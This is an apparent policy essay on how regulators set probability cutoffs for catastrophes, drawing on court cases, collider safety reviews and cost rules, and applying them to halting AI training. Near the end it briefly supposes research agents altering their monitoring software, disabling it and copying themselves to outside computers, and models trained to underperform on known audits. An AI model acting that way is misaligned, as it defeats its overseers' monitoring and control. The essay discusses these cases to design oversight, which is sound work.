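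Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the lead opinion, argued that Congress had asked for safe workplaces, not risk-free ones, just as few people call driving unsafe even though it can be fatal. OSHA therefore had to show a significant risk before it could regulate. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor. He left the agency to decide where between these figures a risk becomes significant. The agency did not have to calculate the risk exactly and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

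Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. In practice, it delayed their protection until 1987, when OSHA issued the same limit again after estimating the risk and finding it far above one in a thousand. The agency has since treated a risk of one in a thousand over a working lifetime as clearly significant.

Stevens's lower figure applies to a single drink, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If 330 million Americans each drank one such glass a day, about 120 would die of it every year. The ruling has lasted because it depends on the meaning of "safe" and on who has to produce the evidence, not on the one-in-a-billion figure.

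### Britain's limits and the natural background

In its 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable. It normally considers a risk intolerable above one in 1,000 a year for workers, or one in 10,000 for members of the public. Between these levels, employers must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

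HSE defends the lower limit by pointing out that an average person in Britain has roughly a one in 100 chance of dying in any year, so another one in a million hardly changes it. The European Commission challenged part of the British system, arguing that employers should have to ensure safety even where this was not "reasonably practicable". The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007. The ruling allowed Britain to keep weighing costs against safety for risks in the middle range, but the court did not examine the numerical limits.

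In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg defends a similar comparison for radiation. He argues that people have always lived with natural radiation, so an added dose that is small by comparison cannot do much harm. The cutoff could be the amount by which natural radiation varies from place to place, about 20% of the average. Weinberg admits that any such level is "somewhat arbitrary" but expects endless disputes without one. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* gives another practical reason for a cutoff. Some laws, read literally, would require officials to regulate trivial risks, and a cutoff lets them avoid this without openly trading lives for money.

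These arguments work for risks that strike people separately. If everyone in Britain faced an independent one-in-a-million risk of death each year, about 70 people would die annually. A one-in-a-million annual risk of human extinction poses the same risk to each person, but in any given year it would almost certainly kill nobody, with a tiny chance of killing everyone at once. HSE treats large accidents separately for this reason. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the probability is higher than one in 5,000 a year.

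That limit corresponds to 0.01 expected deaths a year. If HSE kept expected deaths constant as accidents became larger, the limit for an accident that killed eight billion people would be one in 800 billion a year. HSE has never proposed this, and nobody could check whether an AI company met it. Weinberg also suggested a figure for accidents, but it concerned compensation, which nobody would be alive to receive after an extinction. He proposed that the law treat a very large accident as an act of God if its estimated probability was below about one in a billion a year, and that Congress decide on compensation beyond a fixed amount.

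### The 1% rule for asteroids

The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a formal notice when an object wider than about 10 meters has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. On January 29, 2025, it issued one for the asteroid 2024 YR4, which was 40 to 90 meters across and could have destroyed a city, because the chance of an impact in December 2032 had passed 1%. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on February 18 and fell to 0.004% within a week.

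The probability rose because astronomers had narrowed the asteroid's predicted position, not because they had found evidence of a collision. Early observations leave a long strip of space in which the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. As new observations shorten the strip, the Earth takes up a larger share of it, so the probability rises. Usually the strip eventually shrinks until it no longer includes the Earth, and the probability drops sharply.

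The 1% rule worked well in this false alarm because the notice committed governments to very little. Astronomers pointed more telescopes at the asteroid, and space agencies discussed a mission to deflect it but did not launch one. The same cutoff would be much harder to defend for deciding whether to act against a larger object. An asteroid with a 0.9% chance of killing everyone would fall below the cutoff, but the expected death toll would be 72 million. A simple rule is enough for notices because astronomers publish smaller probabilities too, and rate the danger on scales that also account for an asteroid's size.

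### From worst cases to credible evidence

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued rules for cases in which important information was missing and too expensive or impossible to obtain. Under those rules, which are no longer in force, an agency that wanted to go ahead had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was.

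Courts enforced this rule. In 1983 a federal appeals court ordered the Army Corps of Engineers to analyze what would happen if a supertanker lost its whole cargo of oil in Galveston Bay, although the Corps considered such a spill too remote. The Council came to think the rule encouraged endless speculation, because someone can always imagine a worse case, and replaced it in 1986. Agencies still had to consider low-probability catastrophes, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on pure conjecture.

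The new test set no minimum probability. An official could not dismiss a one-in-a-million disaster as too improbable if good evidence supported the estimate, but did not have to study a disaster that someone had made up. The test therefore resembles the view that a risk becomes Pascalian when its probability is invented, whatever its size.

The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute about a proposed ski resort in Washington State. An appeals court had ordered the Forest Service to analyze the worst case for the local mule deer, and the justices unanimously reversed. They held that the National Environmental Policy Act had never required worst-case analysis. They also accepted the Council on Environmental Quality's reason for abandoning it, that attention to highly speculative harms could distort a decision. They thought the new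 test would direct attention to the consequences that mattered most to the public and the agency.

The Council repealed the rule containing this test, along with all its other regulations under the Act, effective April 2025. That January, President Trump had withdrawn the order on which the Council based its power to issue binding rules, and some judges had begun to doubt that the Council ever had this power. Because the repeal was about who may make the rules, it did not discredit the evidence test. *Robertson* still stands, and the Act still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects. But each agency now sets its own procedures, and no government-wide regulation states that an improbable catastrophe can be foreseeable.

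### Treating a small risk as zero

Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. In the best-known case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tell its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would never leak from permanent storage. No permanent storage site existed, and the Commission admitted that it could not be certain the assumption was correct.

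The Court upheld the assumption without dissent. The Commission had studied and disclosed the uncertainty, and had balanced the optimistic figure with pessimistic ones elsewhere in the same analysis, such as the assumption that certain gases would all escape before workers sealed the site. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science.

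This deference had limits. By 2012 the government had tried to abandon its planned storage site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the Commission still assumed that a site would be ready when necessary. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the Commission had to examine what would happen if no site ever opened. The judges held that an agency may skip examining the consequences of a harm only if the harm is so remote and speculative that its probability is effectively zero. Otherwise it must consider both the probability and the size of the harm.

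The two rulings are compatible because the Commission had examined the risk before setting it to zero in 1983, but had left out a plausible failure in 2012. A government that ignored a one-in-a-million risk from AI after a published study would resemble the Commission in 1983. If it ignored the risk because a company had promised to solve the problem later, its position would be weaker, like the Commission's in 2012.

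### From improbability to imminence

American judges have also used an expected-value test in a case about political speech. In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Ten received five years in prison and one received three. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951).

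Chief Justice Fred Vinson took the test from Judge Learned Hand, who had heard the case in the lower court. Under the test, courts decide whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech. Hand had used similar arithmetic in 1947 to decide when a barge owner had been careless. He thought an owner should take a precaution if it costs less than the loss from an accident multiplied by its probability.

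A court can estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm in a barge case. In *Dennis*, nobody estimated the probability, and the evil was the violent overthrow of the government, which is so grave that hardly any discount for improbability could make it small. Vinson denied that the chance of success mattered and argued that the government need not wait until the rebels were about to strike. Justice William Douglas replied in dissent that the defendants were "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" who posed no immediate danger. Prosecutors later indicted more than a hundred other Communist Party officials.

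The Court began to retreat from *Dennis* in 1957. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had threatened "revengeance" at a filmed rally. Since then, a state may punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The gravity of the harm they advocate no longer makes up for its remoteness. The Court never formally overruled *Dennis*, but *Brandenburg* replaced its test for incitement.

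The opinion in *Brandenburg* hardly explains why imminence matters, but Justice Louis Brandeis had explained in 1927 that people should answer a dangerous idea if there is time, and that only an emergency can justify suppressing it. The imminence requirement therefore depends on a milder remedy being available, and it is specific to speech. OSHA can limit benzene even though leukemia may take years to develop, because argument cannot protect workers who have already breathed the chemical. A government would have to meet the *Brandenburg* test to punish researchers for advocating faster AI progress, but not to inspect a data center.

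### How physicists reassured the public about colliders

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes what may be the first cutoff for the risk that an experiment could destroy the world. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the tests if the chance had been above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

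Kent found no calculation that could have produced this number. The Los Alamos analysis argued from physical principles that such a fire could not spread and gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head".

The question came up again in 1999, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was about to open at Brookhaven National Laboratory. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a reader named Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* about black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that the collider could not credibly make one, but added that it might produce strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter. A strangelet with certain properties could convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this disaster "not plausible",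 but journalists became interested. Brookhaven then asked four physicists to review the danger, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) lists Wilczek among them.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws firmly excluded a catastrophe. It also argued, relying less on theory, that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The reviewers used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the probability that ten years of experiments would destroy the Earth. Kent multiplied such limits by the world's population, then about six billion.

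| Assumptions about strangelets | Limit in the first version | Limit in the revised version | Expected deaths at the revised limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least cautious | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| More cautious | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Most cautious | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

In the first version, the reviewers said that even a limit of one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". A second group used the observed rate of exploding stars to set a limit of one in 50 million for a ten-year run, which allows 120 expected deaths. It concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but that is 50 million ten-year runs, and at that limit one would expect the collider to destroy the Earth once.

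These figures are upper limits, not estimates, as Kent stresses, and the true risk could be zero. Kent objected that the reviewers treated the limits as reassuring without asking how small a risk of killing everyone would have to be to be acceptable. Kent compared the collider with official policy on radiation and concluded that the risk should be no higher than about one in 10¹⁵ a year, or about six millionths of an expected death a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

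Almost no argument could show that a risk is that low, because the chance that the argument contains a mistake is far larger. Kent concedes that a sufficiently reassuring argument may be impossible to find. If applied strictly, this standard might have stopped the collider and perhaps many other experiments for which somebody could imagine a disaster.

Kent's criticism changed the review. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, reports that the revised version explicitly declined to decide what level of risk was acceptable. The reviewers admitted that strangelets with particular properties would invalidate all the limits based on observation, but they continued to rely on the theoretical argument, which Kent did not dispute. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reconsider its approval in light of the revision, and in 2003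 Brookhaven's website still linked to the original review. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits on risk well before an experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in it.

### Lawsuits against the end of the world

The safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) changed as physicists learned more. Advances in theory had undermined Wilczek's argument that colliders could not make black holes. In 2001, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), two teams showed that the LHC could make them under certain assumptions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that the black holes would evaporate at once. A later analysis considered black holes that did not evaporate, and used astronomy to argue that under some scenarios they would grow too slowly to matter.

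*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) combined these arguments and found "no basis for any concerns". It also used data from RHIC, which strengthened the case against strangelets. The later argument was stronger than the earlier one because it still held if black holes formed and did not evaporate, although the changes can look like excuses.

Walter Wagner, who had written the 1999 letter, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the LHC. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid for only a small part of the machine and did not control it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, holding that speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner the right to sue. Neither court had to decide whether the physicists were right. The European Court of Human Rights also refused an emergency request to stop the collider.

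Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed the philosophical problem more directly in 2010, when a German citizen asked it to make the government act against the experiments. The judges replied that the size of the alleged harm, even the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse her from explaining how the experiments could cause it. She also had to engage with the scientific evidence against her claim rather than rely on a general distrust of physics. Otherwise, they reasoned, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning.

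This answers Pascal's mugger directly without setting a minimum probability, but it is easier to apply to colliders than to AI. Physicists could cite a well-tested theory and billions of years of natural collisions, and few experts supported the complainant. With AI acceleration, some leading experts are giving the warnings, and no natural experiment shows that the process is safe.

Kent (2026) returns to the subject in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* and expects that the early collider arguments would meet much stronger resistance today. Kent also warns against letting every new hypothesis paralyze research. Before acting on a large expected loss, people need a lower limit on its probability and should compare the loss with other dangers of similar expected size. The collider reviewers had calculated only upper limits, which can show that a danger is small but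 not that it is large enough to justify action.

### Guidance for American agencies

Most American regulators analyze costs and benefits under Circular A-4, instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The 2003 version gives little guidance on improbable catastrophes. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, points out that it tells agencies to present several plausible scenarios when they cannot estimate probabilities, but not how to construct the scenarios or use them.

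Farber proposed borrowing the environmental rule of 1986, partly because agencies and courts already knew it. Agencies could then use newer methods, such as taking a weighted average of the best and worst expected results under competing models. Suppose one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion. An agency that gave the more pessimistic model a weight of 70% would plan for $7.3 billion of harm. But if the second model predicted human extinction, it would dominate the average at almost any weight, so the agency would first have to decide whether credible evidence supported that model. The result would depend mostly on this evidence test, and the government has since repealed the rule that contained it.

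Phillips-Robins also wanted to amend the circular to make agencies add a plausible written argument when their estimates depended heavily on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. To justify a training halt, an agency would have to explain how the catastrophe might happen and why a halt would help, rather than just multiply a one-in-a-billion probability by 10¹⁶ lives.

Some agencies ignore risks only because they fall below an arbitrary probability, and a separate set of principles would tell them not to. Agencies would keep a list of the catastrophic risks in their field. An executive order would require each relevant agency to report every year on what experts thought of those risks and what it planned to do about them. Phillips-Robins argues that having to give reasons makes officials think harder and lets Congress and the public check them. The proposal is weak because it does not define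 "plausible." A skilled writer can make many disasters sound plausible, so officials would still need something like the evidence test to tell a sound explanation from one that is merely persuasive.

The government rewrote Circular A-4 in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and that the Office of Management and Budget rescinded it in February 2025. The executive order behind this change reinstated the 2003 text (Federal Register, 2025). Cordes, an official reviewer of the 2023 draft, thinks the old version is still useful but could have been improved (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

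Returning to the 2003 version reduces the weight of distant catastrophes. Its default discount rate is 7% a year, compared with 1.7% in the 2023 draft. A loss thirty years from now counts for about 13% of its value at 7% and 60% at 1.7%. Under the 2003 version, agencies should also focus on people in the United States and report effects abroad separately. At $10 million per life, the main analysis would then count human extinction as a loss of about $3.3 quadrillion, compared with $80 quadrillion if it included everyone in the world.

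Judges have become more demanding about costs. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026) describes a series of rulings that require a regulation's benefits to bear a reasonable relation to its costs. In 2023, for example, an appeals court struck down a rule requiring tracking devices on fishing boats because it found the benefits insignificant next to the expense and loss of privacy. Graham and Noe warn that they may be biased because they both worked in the White House office that reviews regulations, but the rulings are clear.

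An emergency doesn't remove these limits. In January 2022, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Supreme Court blocked an OSHA rule that would have made many employers require workers either to be vaccinated or to wear masks and test regularly. On the same day, it allowed a narrower requirement that staff in federally funded health facilities be vaccinated. The disease was equally dangerous in both cases, but the rulings differed because Congress had authorized the health facility requirement more clearly. Graham and Noe conclude that targeted, well-supported rules may survive where broad ones fail.

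The 2025 order adds another obstacle by requiring an agency that issues a new regulation to identify at least ten old ones to repeal. The order exempts national security regulations, so officials could avoid this requirement by regulating AI acceleration as a security threat, but they would still have to justify the regulation in court.

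## Setting and defending a cutoff for AI acceleration warnings

Legislators and AI companies have begun to write cutoffs for AI catastrophes. Most specify how large a disaster must be but describe its probability only in words such as "foreseeable" or "imminent". Someone still has to decide how unlikely a disaster must be before a government may ignore it.

### Cutoffs in current rules and proposals

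California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

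The law puts no number on "material" and has no higher category for larger disasters. A warning of eight billion deaths therefore triggers the same duties as a warning of 51, so nobody gains much by exaggerating. The duties are fairly mild. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries matter for AI acceleration because a company may use a model for research long before selling it.

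The European Commission describes the European Union's Code of Practice as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, companies commit to deciding whether a model's "systemic risks" are acceptable, and to basing their decision to develop, sell or use the model on that judgment. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies must define measurable risk tiers in advance, so they cannot relax their standards just before a release. But each company chooses how much risk it finds acceptable, so two companies could measure the same risk in the same way and still make different decisions about whether to go ahead.

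Anthropic has proposed a cutoff for blocking a model. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion come from California. Commerce Department officials would need to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model.

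Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the judge would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode adds that the draft directs the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft gives no help to a judge who has to compare the two, though a judge could argue that the finding of an imminent catastrophe already covers the harm of leaving the model available.

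Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the standard should not be so high that the government never uses it. Cimino compared the proposal to emergency orders against workplace and chemical hazards, and accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that those hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with advanced AI could be permanent. Mowshowitz wants the government to block a model first and argue in court afterward. Even for workplace hazards, officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

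The word "imminent" is a particular problem for warnings about AI acceleration. A court could hardly find an imminent danger in METR's evidence of acceleration, since METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk. If the loop then sped up as Chan and colleagues fear, the government might have only weeks between the first evidence of imminent danger and the loss of control.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that can take effect earlier, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1 of the policy because the old wording could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In Cotra's simple model, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 1.4.

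In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, though its policy allows either basis. A threshold based on expectations can take effect before the danger arrives, but it relies on the company's own forecasts.

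None of these rules sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies define an acceptable level of risk and use it to help set limits on capabilities. Companies would then rely mainly on those limits, because estimates of risk are still unreliable. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

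The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a more direct limit, which would require developers to show that the risk of extinction is below about one in 100 million a year. With eight billion people alive, that allows up to 80 expected deaths a year. But the limit applies to the baseline risk, so it cannot be used to judge whether a particular measure is worth its cost.

### Three warnings and one training halt

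Suppose a training halt would cost $150 billion, and an official receives three warnings of human extinction. Warning A describes a 5% risk, and the halt would remove a hundredth of it. Warning B describes a risk of one in 10,000, and the halt would remove a tenth. Warning C describes a risk of one in a billion, and the halt would remove half.

The official first counts only the 340 million Americans now alive. At $10 million each, their deaths would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The official then counts 10¹⁶ present and future lives, also at $10 million each.

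| Warning | Baseline risk | Risk reduction | Benefit, counting 340 million lives | Benefit, counting 10¹⁶ lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | $1.7 trillion | $50 quintillion |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | $1 quintillion |
| C | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2 billion | $1.7 million | $50 trillion |

The next table shows which warnings would justify the halt if the official maximizes expected value, ignores the most extreme one in a million futures (tail discounting), or ignores differences that affect less than one in 10,000 of the ranked futures (quantile discounting).

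| Rule | Counting 340 million lives | Counting 10¹⁶ lives |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | A | A, B and C |
| Tail discounting at 1 in a million | A | A and B |
| Quantile discounting at 1 in 10,000 | A | A |

If only living Americans count, every rule justifies the halt for Warning A but not for B or C. If future people count, expected value justifies the halt in all three cases. Tail discounting justifies it for A and B but not for C, because C's whole risk lies within the futures that rule leaves out, while B's baseline risk is a hundred times too large to fit within them. Quantile discounting justifies the halt only for A, because it depends on the size of the risk reduction.

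Even so, an official who uses tail discounting can reject C only if other dangers, such as nuclear war, do not already account for all the futures that the official ignores. If they do, the halt is again worth $50 trillion when 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. Therefore, an official who wants to reject C reliably needs quantile discounting, a limit on the stakes, or a rule about evidence.

The verdict on A is fairly robust. The halt would still break even if it removed only about an eleventh as much risk as the official thinks. It would also pass if extinction were assigned a much lower value. Phillips-Robins cites a "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, which would make the halt worth $300 billion. The verdict on B is less certain. The halt's benefits to living Americans would justify its cost if it removed 44% of the risk instead of 10%. For C, even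 removing the whole risk would be worth only $3.4 million to them.

A government that rejects a halt can still act on the warning. Suppose mandatory audits cost $1 billion and would remove a hundredth of the risk in B. That one-in-a-million reduction is worth $3.4 billion to living Americans, more than the audits cost. A government therefore needs a different cutoff for each step of escalation. Counting only living Americans, the $150 billion halt must lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 23,000 to be worth its cost, and the audits by at least one in 3.4 million.

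### What the cutoff measures

Officials would compare these precise-looking cutoffs with rough estimates. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages in their survey as summaries of what experts believe, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line they used for comparison. The 95% interval around their 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval measures uncertainty in the panel's average but doesn't account for how far the whole panel might be from the truth.

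Officials can reduce this problem by testing a range instead of a single number. Suppose each estimate of the risk reduction could be ten times too high or ten times too low. The halt in warning A would be worth between $170 billion and $17 trillion to living Americans, so it passes throughout the range. In C it would be worth at most $17 million, so it always fails. The result depends on the exact number only in B, where the halt would be worth between $3.4 billion and $340 billion. An official could order audits in B and put off the decision about a halt.

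Another option is to measure AI research directly. Chan and colleagues want companies to report, among other things, how much of their research AI performs and whether it takes part in high-stakes research decisions. But a company can manipulate such figures. Anthropic's figure of 26% counts work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. If training had to halt at 50%, a company could stay below that level by having its staff briefly approve each step. OpenAI instead reports that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, so a single percentage would be hard to apply to both companies.

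Auditors with access to the work records would make this kind of manipulation harder. They could check whether the human approvals changed anything and compare the reported share with the speed of progress and the company's spending on computing power. A company could still fool them, but it would have to falsify several measurements consistently.

These indicators are better grounds for starting an audit than for ordering a halt. They measure how fast research is moving, but a fast company with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a slow one without them. An official who wants to halt training also needs at least a rough estimate of how much risk the halt would remove.

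### Who makes the estimate

Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would check each company's models and notify the Commerce Department of any imminent risk within 72 hours. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But evaluators would need no license, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. An evaluator who reported too many dangers might lose customers even if every company followed the payment rule.

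The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged that AI users and the general public are most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers and governments are most responsible for addressing them. A company that estimates its own risk is therefore deciding largely for other people, who would suffer most of the harm if the estimate was too low.

A government could avoid this by licensing evaluators, assigning them to companies and paying them from a tax on the industry. But officials might choose evaluators who gave the answers they wanted. They could then use a warning to shut down a company they disliked, or dismiss a warning about one they favored. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its bill partly to protect itself from an administration that had already targeted the company.

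Dividing the work would make both kinds of abuse harder. Evaluators would estimate the risk without knowing which measure the government preferred. The agency would choose the measure, and a court would quickly review whether the agency had followed its published cutoff. The judge would not have to produce a new estimate, which Anthropic's draft might require. If the company, the evaluator and outside forecasters disagreed widely, the agency would have to publish all their estimates and explain which assumption caused the difference. This would prevent the agency from quietly picking the most convenient estimate, though the estimates could still be inaccurate.

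### Adding related risks together

SB 53 counts deaths and damage from a single incident. That makes the law easier to apply, but a cutoff for each incident or each model can miss a large total. Suppose a regulator ignores any risk below one in 10,000 and approves 50 training runs in a year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. Every run passes, but the total risk could be as high as one in 2,000, the same amount that the halt in warning A would remove.

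The regulator could instead set an annual limit on total risk for the whole industry, and each approved run would use up part of it. Developers would object that adding the risks overstates the danger. If all 50 runs depend on the same safety method, and there is a one in 100,000 chance that the method fails for all of them at once, the total risk is still one in 100,000. The regulator can treat the sum as an upper bound and let developers, who have the best information and a reason to provide it, show how much their risks overlap.

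The same problem arises when one process creates several dangers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the draft bill, warns that automated research could increase biological risks, cyber risks and the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose a halt lowers the chance of extinction from each of these risks by one in 50,000. Each reduction is worth $68 billion to living Americans, less than the halt costs. Together they are worth up to $204 billion, so the halt passes the cost-benefit test.

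An official could abuse this by adding dangers until the total was large enough. To prevent that, officials should add only the reductions in risk that the same measure would bring about, and subtract any increases it would cause. If the halt also raised the chance of extinction by one in 50,000 because a more reckless rival took the lead, its benefit would fall to $136 billion, and it would fail the test.

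### Published reasons and a mechanism of harm

Publishing a cutoff in advance makes it harder for officials to invent one for a company they dislike. It also shows companies exactly how much they can do without crossing it. A company that knows auditors will test for a particular capability can train its model to perform badly on that test, or stop just short of the cutoff.

Officials can publish the cutoff and the reasons for it without publishing every test, just as tax authorities tell people what they owe without revealing which returns they will inspect. Trade secrets are harder to handle, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. SB 53 allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security. According to AGORA, companies must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If a government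 used redacted evidence to justify a halt, it could show the full version to a court.

The reasons should also include a mechanism of harm, meaning the steps that would lead to the harm and the step that the measure would interrupt. For example, someone might warn that a company lets its research agents change the software that monitors them, that the agents could turn it off and copy themselves to outside computers, and that a halt would take them offline first. Auditors can check the first claim and test the second. They have nothing to examine in a bare claim that superintelligence will kill 10¹⁶ people, so this requirement excludes a mugger without setting a minimum probability.

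It could also exclude a real danger that nobody has understood yet. Few officials would have predicted the break-in at Hugging Face, and a system much more capable than humans might do something even harder to foresee. Lists of mechanisms can also leave out real dangers. Anthropic's draft covers weapons, cyberattacks and escape, but Chan and colleagues also fear that a modest lead in AI could become decisive and let a company or government avoid the usual checks on its power.

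The requirement should therefore cover how people would lose control, not how they would die or suffer afterward. An official does not have to know what an escaped AI would do to see that nobody could stop it. A warning that lacks even this explanation could still lead to an investigation, which takes few resources, but not to a halt.

### Acting before the proof is complete

A government that waits for proof may get it only after people have lost control of AI. If the government acts on weak evidence, it will order many expensive, unnecessary halts. A short pause can sometimes avoid both mistakes.

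Suppose the halt in warning B would last six months, so a two-week pause would cost about $12 billion. Suppose also that the official's estimate of one in 10,000 reflects a one in ten chance that the risk is really one in 1,000, and otherwise there is no danger. If the danger is real, a halt that removes a tenth of it is worth $340 billion to living Americans, $190 billion more than it costs. If a pause would reveal whether the danger is real, the official could halt only if it is, so the pause has an expected benefit of a tenth of $190 billion, or $19 billion. The pause is therefore worth its cost, although an immediate halt would not be.

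But officials would have to learn the truth in two weeks. METR's team took eleven weeks to study one company, and a pause of that length would cost about $63 billion, far more than the information is worth. This is a good reason to place auditors inside companies before any warning arrives. Chan and colleagues recommend this, and also want governments to monitor high-stakes experiments and develop a way to shut them down. If a catastrophe is unlikely during the investigation, the auditors can work while training continues, which would cost much less.

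### Expiry and review

Cutoffs can also become outdated. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend yearly updates to the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but not to its figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI argues that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

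Even an annual review might be too slow. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality would double nearly four times in the first year, and the next five doublings would take less than five months. A government could instead review its cutoffs whenever an agreed measure of AI progress doubled, with a calendar date as a fallback in case companies manipulated that measure.

A halt also needs an expiry date, because governments sometimes keep emergency powers after an emergency has passed. Deciding what should justify a renewal is difficult. If officials had to show new evidence of danger, they would struggle to renew a successful halt, because a system that is switched off cannot cause new incidents. But a halt might never end if officials could renew it simply because the stakes were still enormous.

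Renewal could depend on the mechanism that justified the halt. If the company's agents can still change the software that monitors them, the government may renew the halt as long as the halt still passes the published cutoff at its current cost. If auditors find that the company has fixed the problem, the halt ends, and anyone who wants another one has to describe a different way people could lose control.
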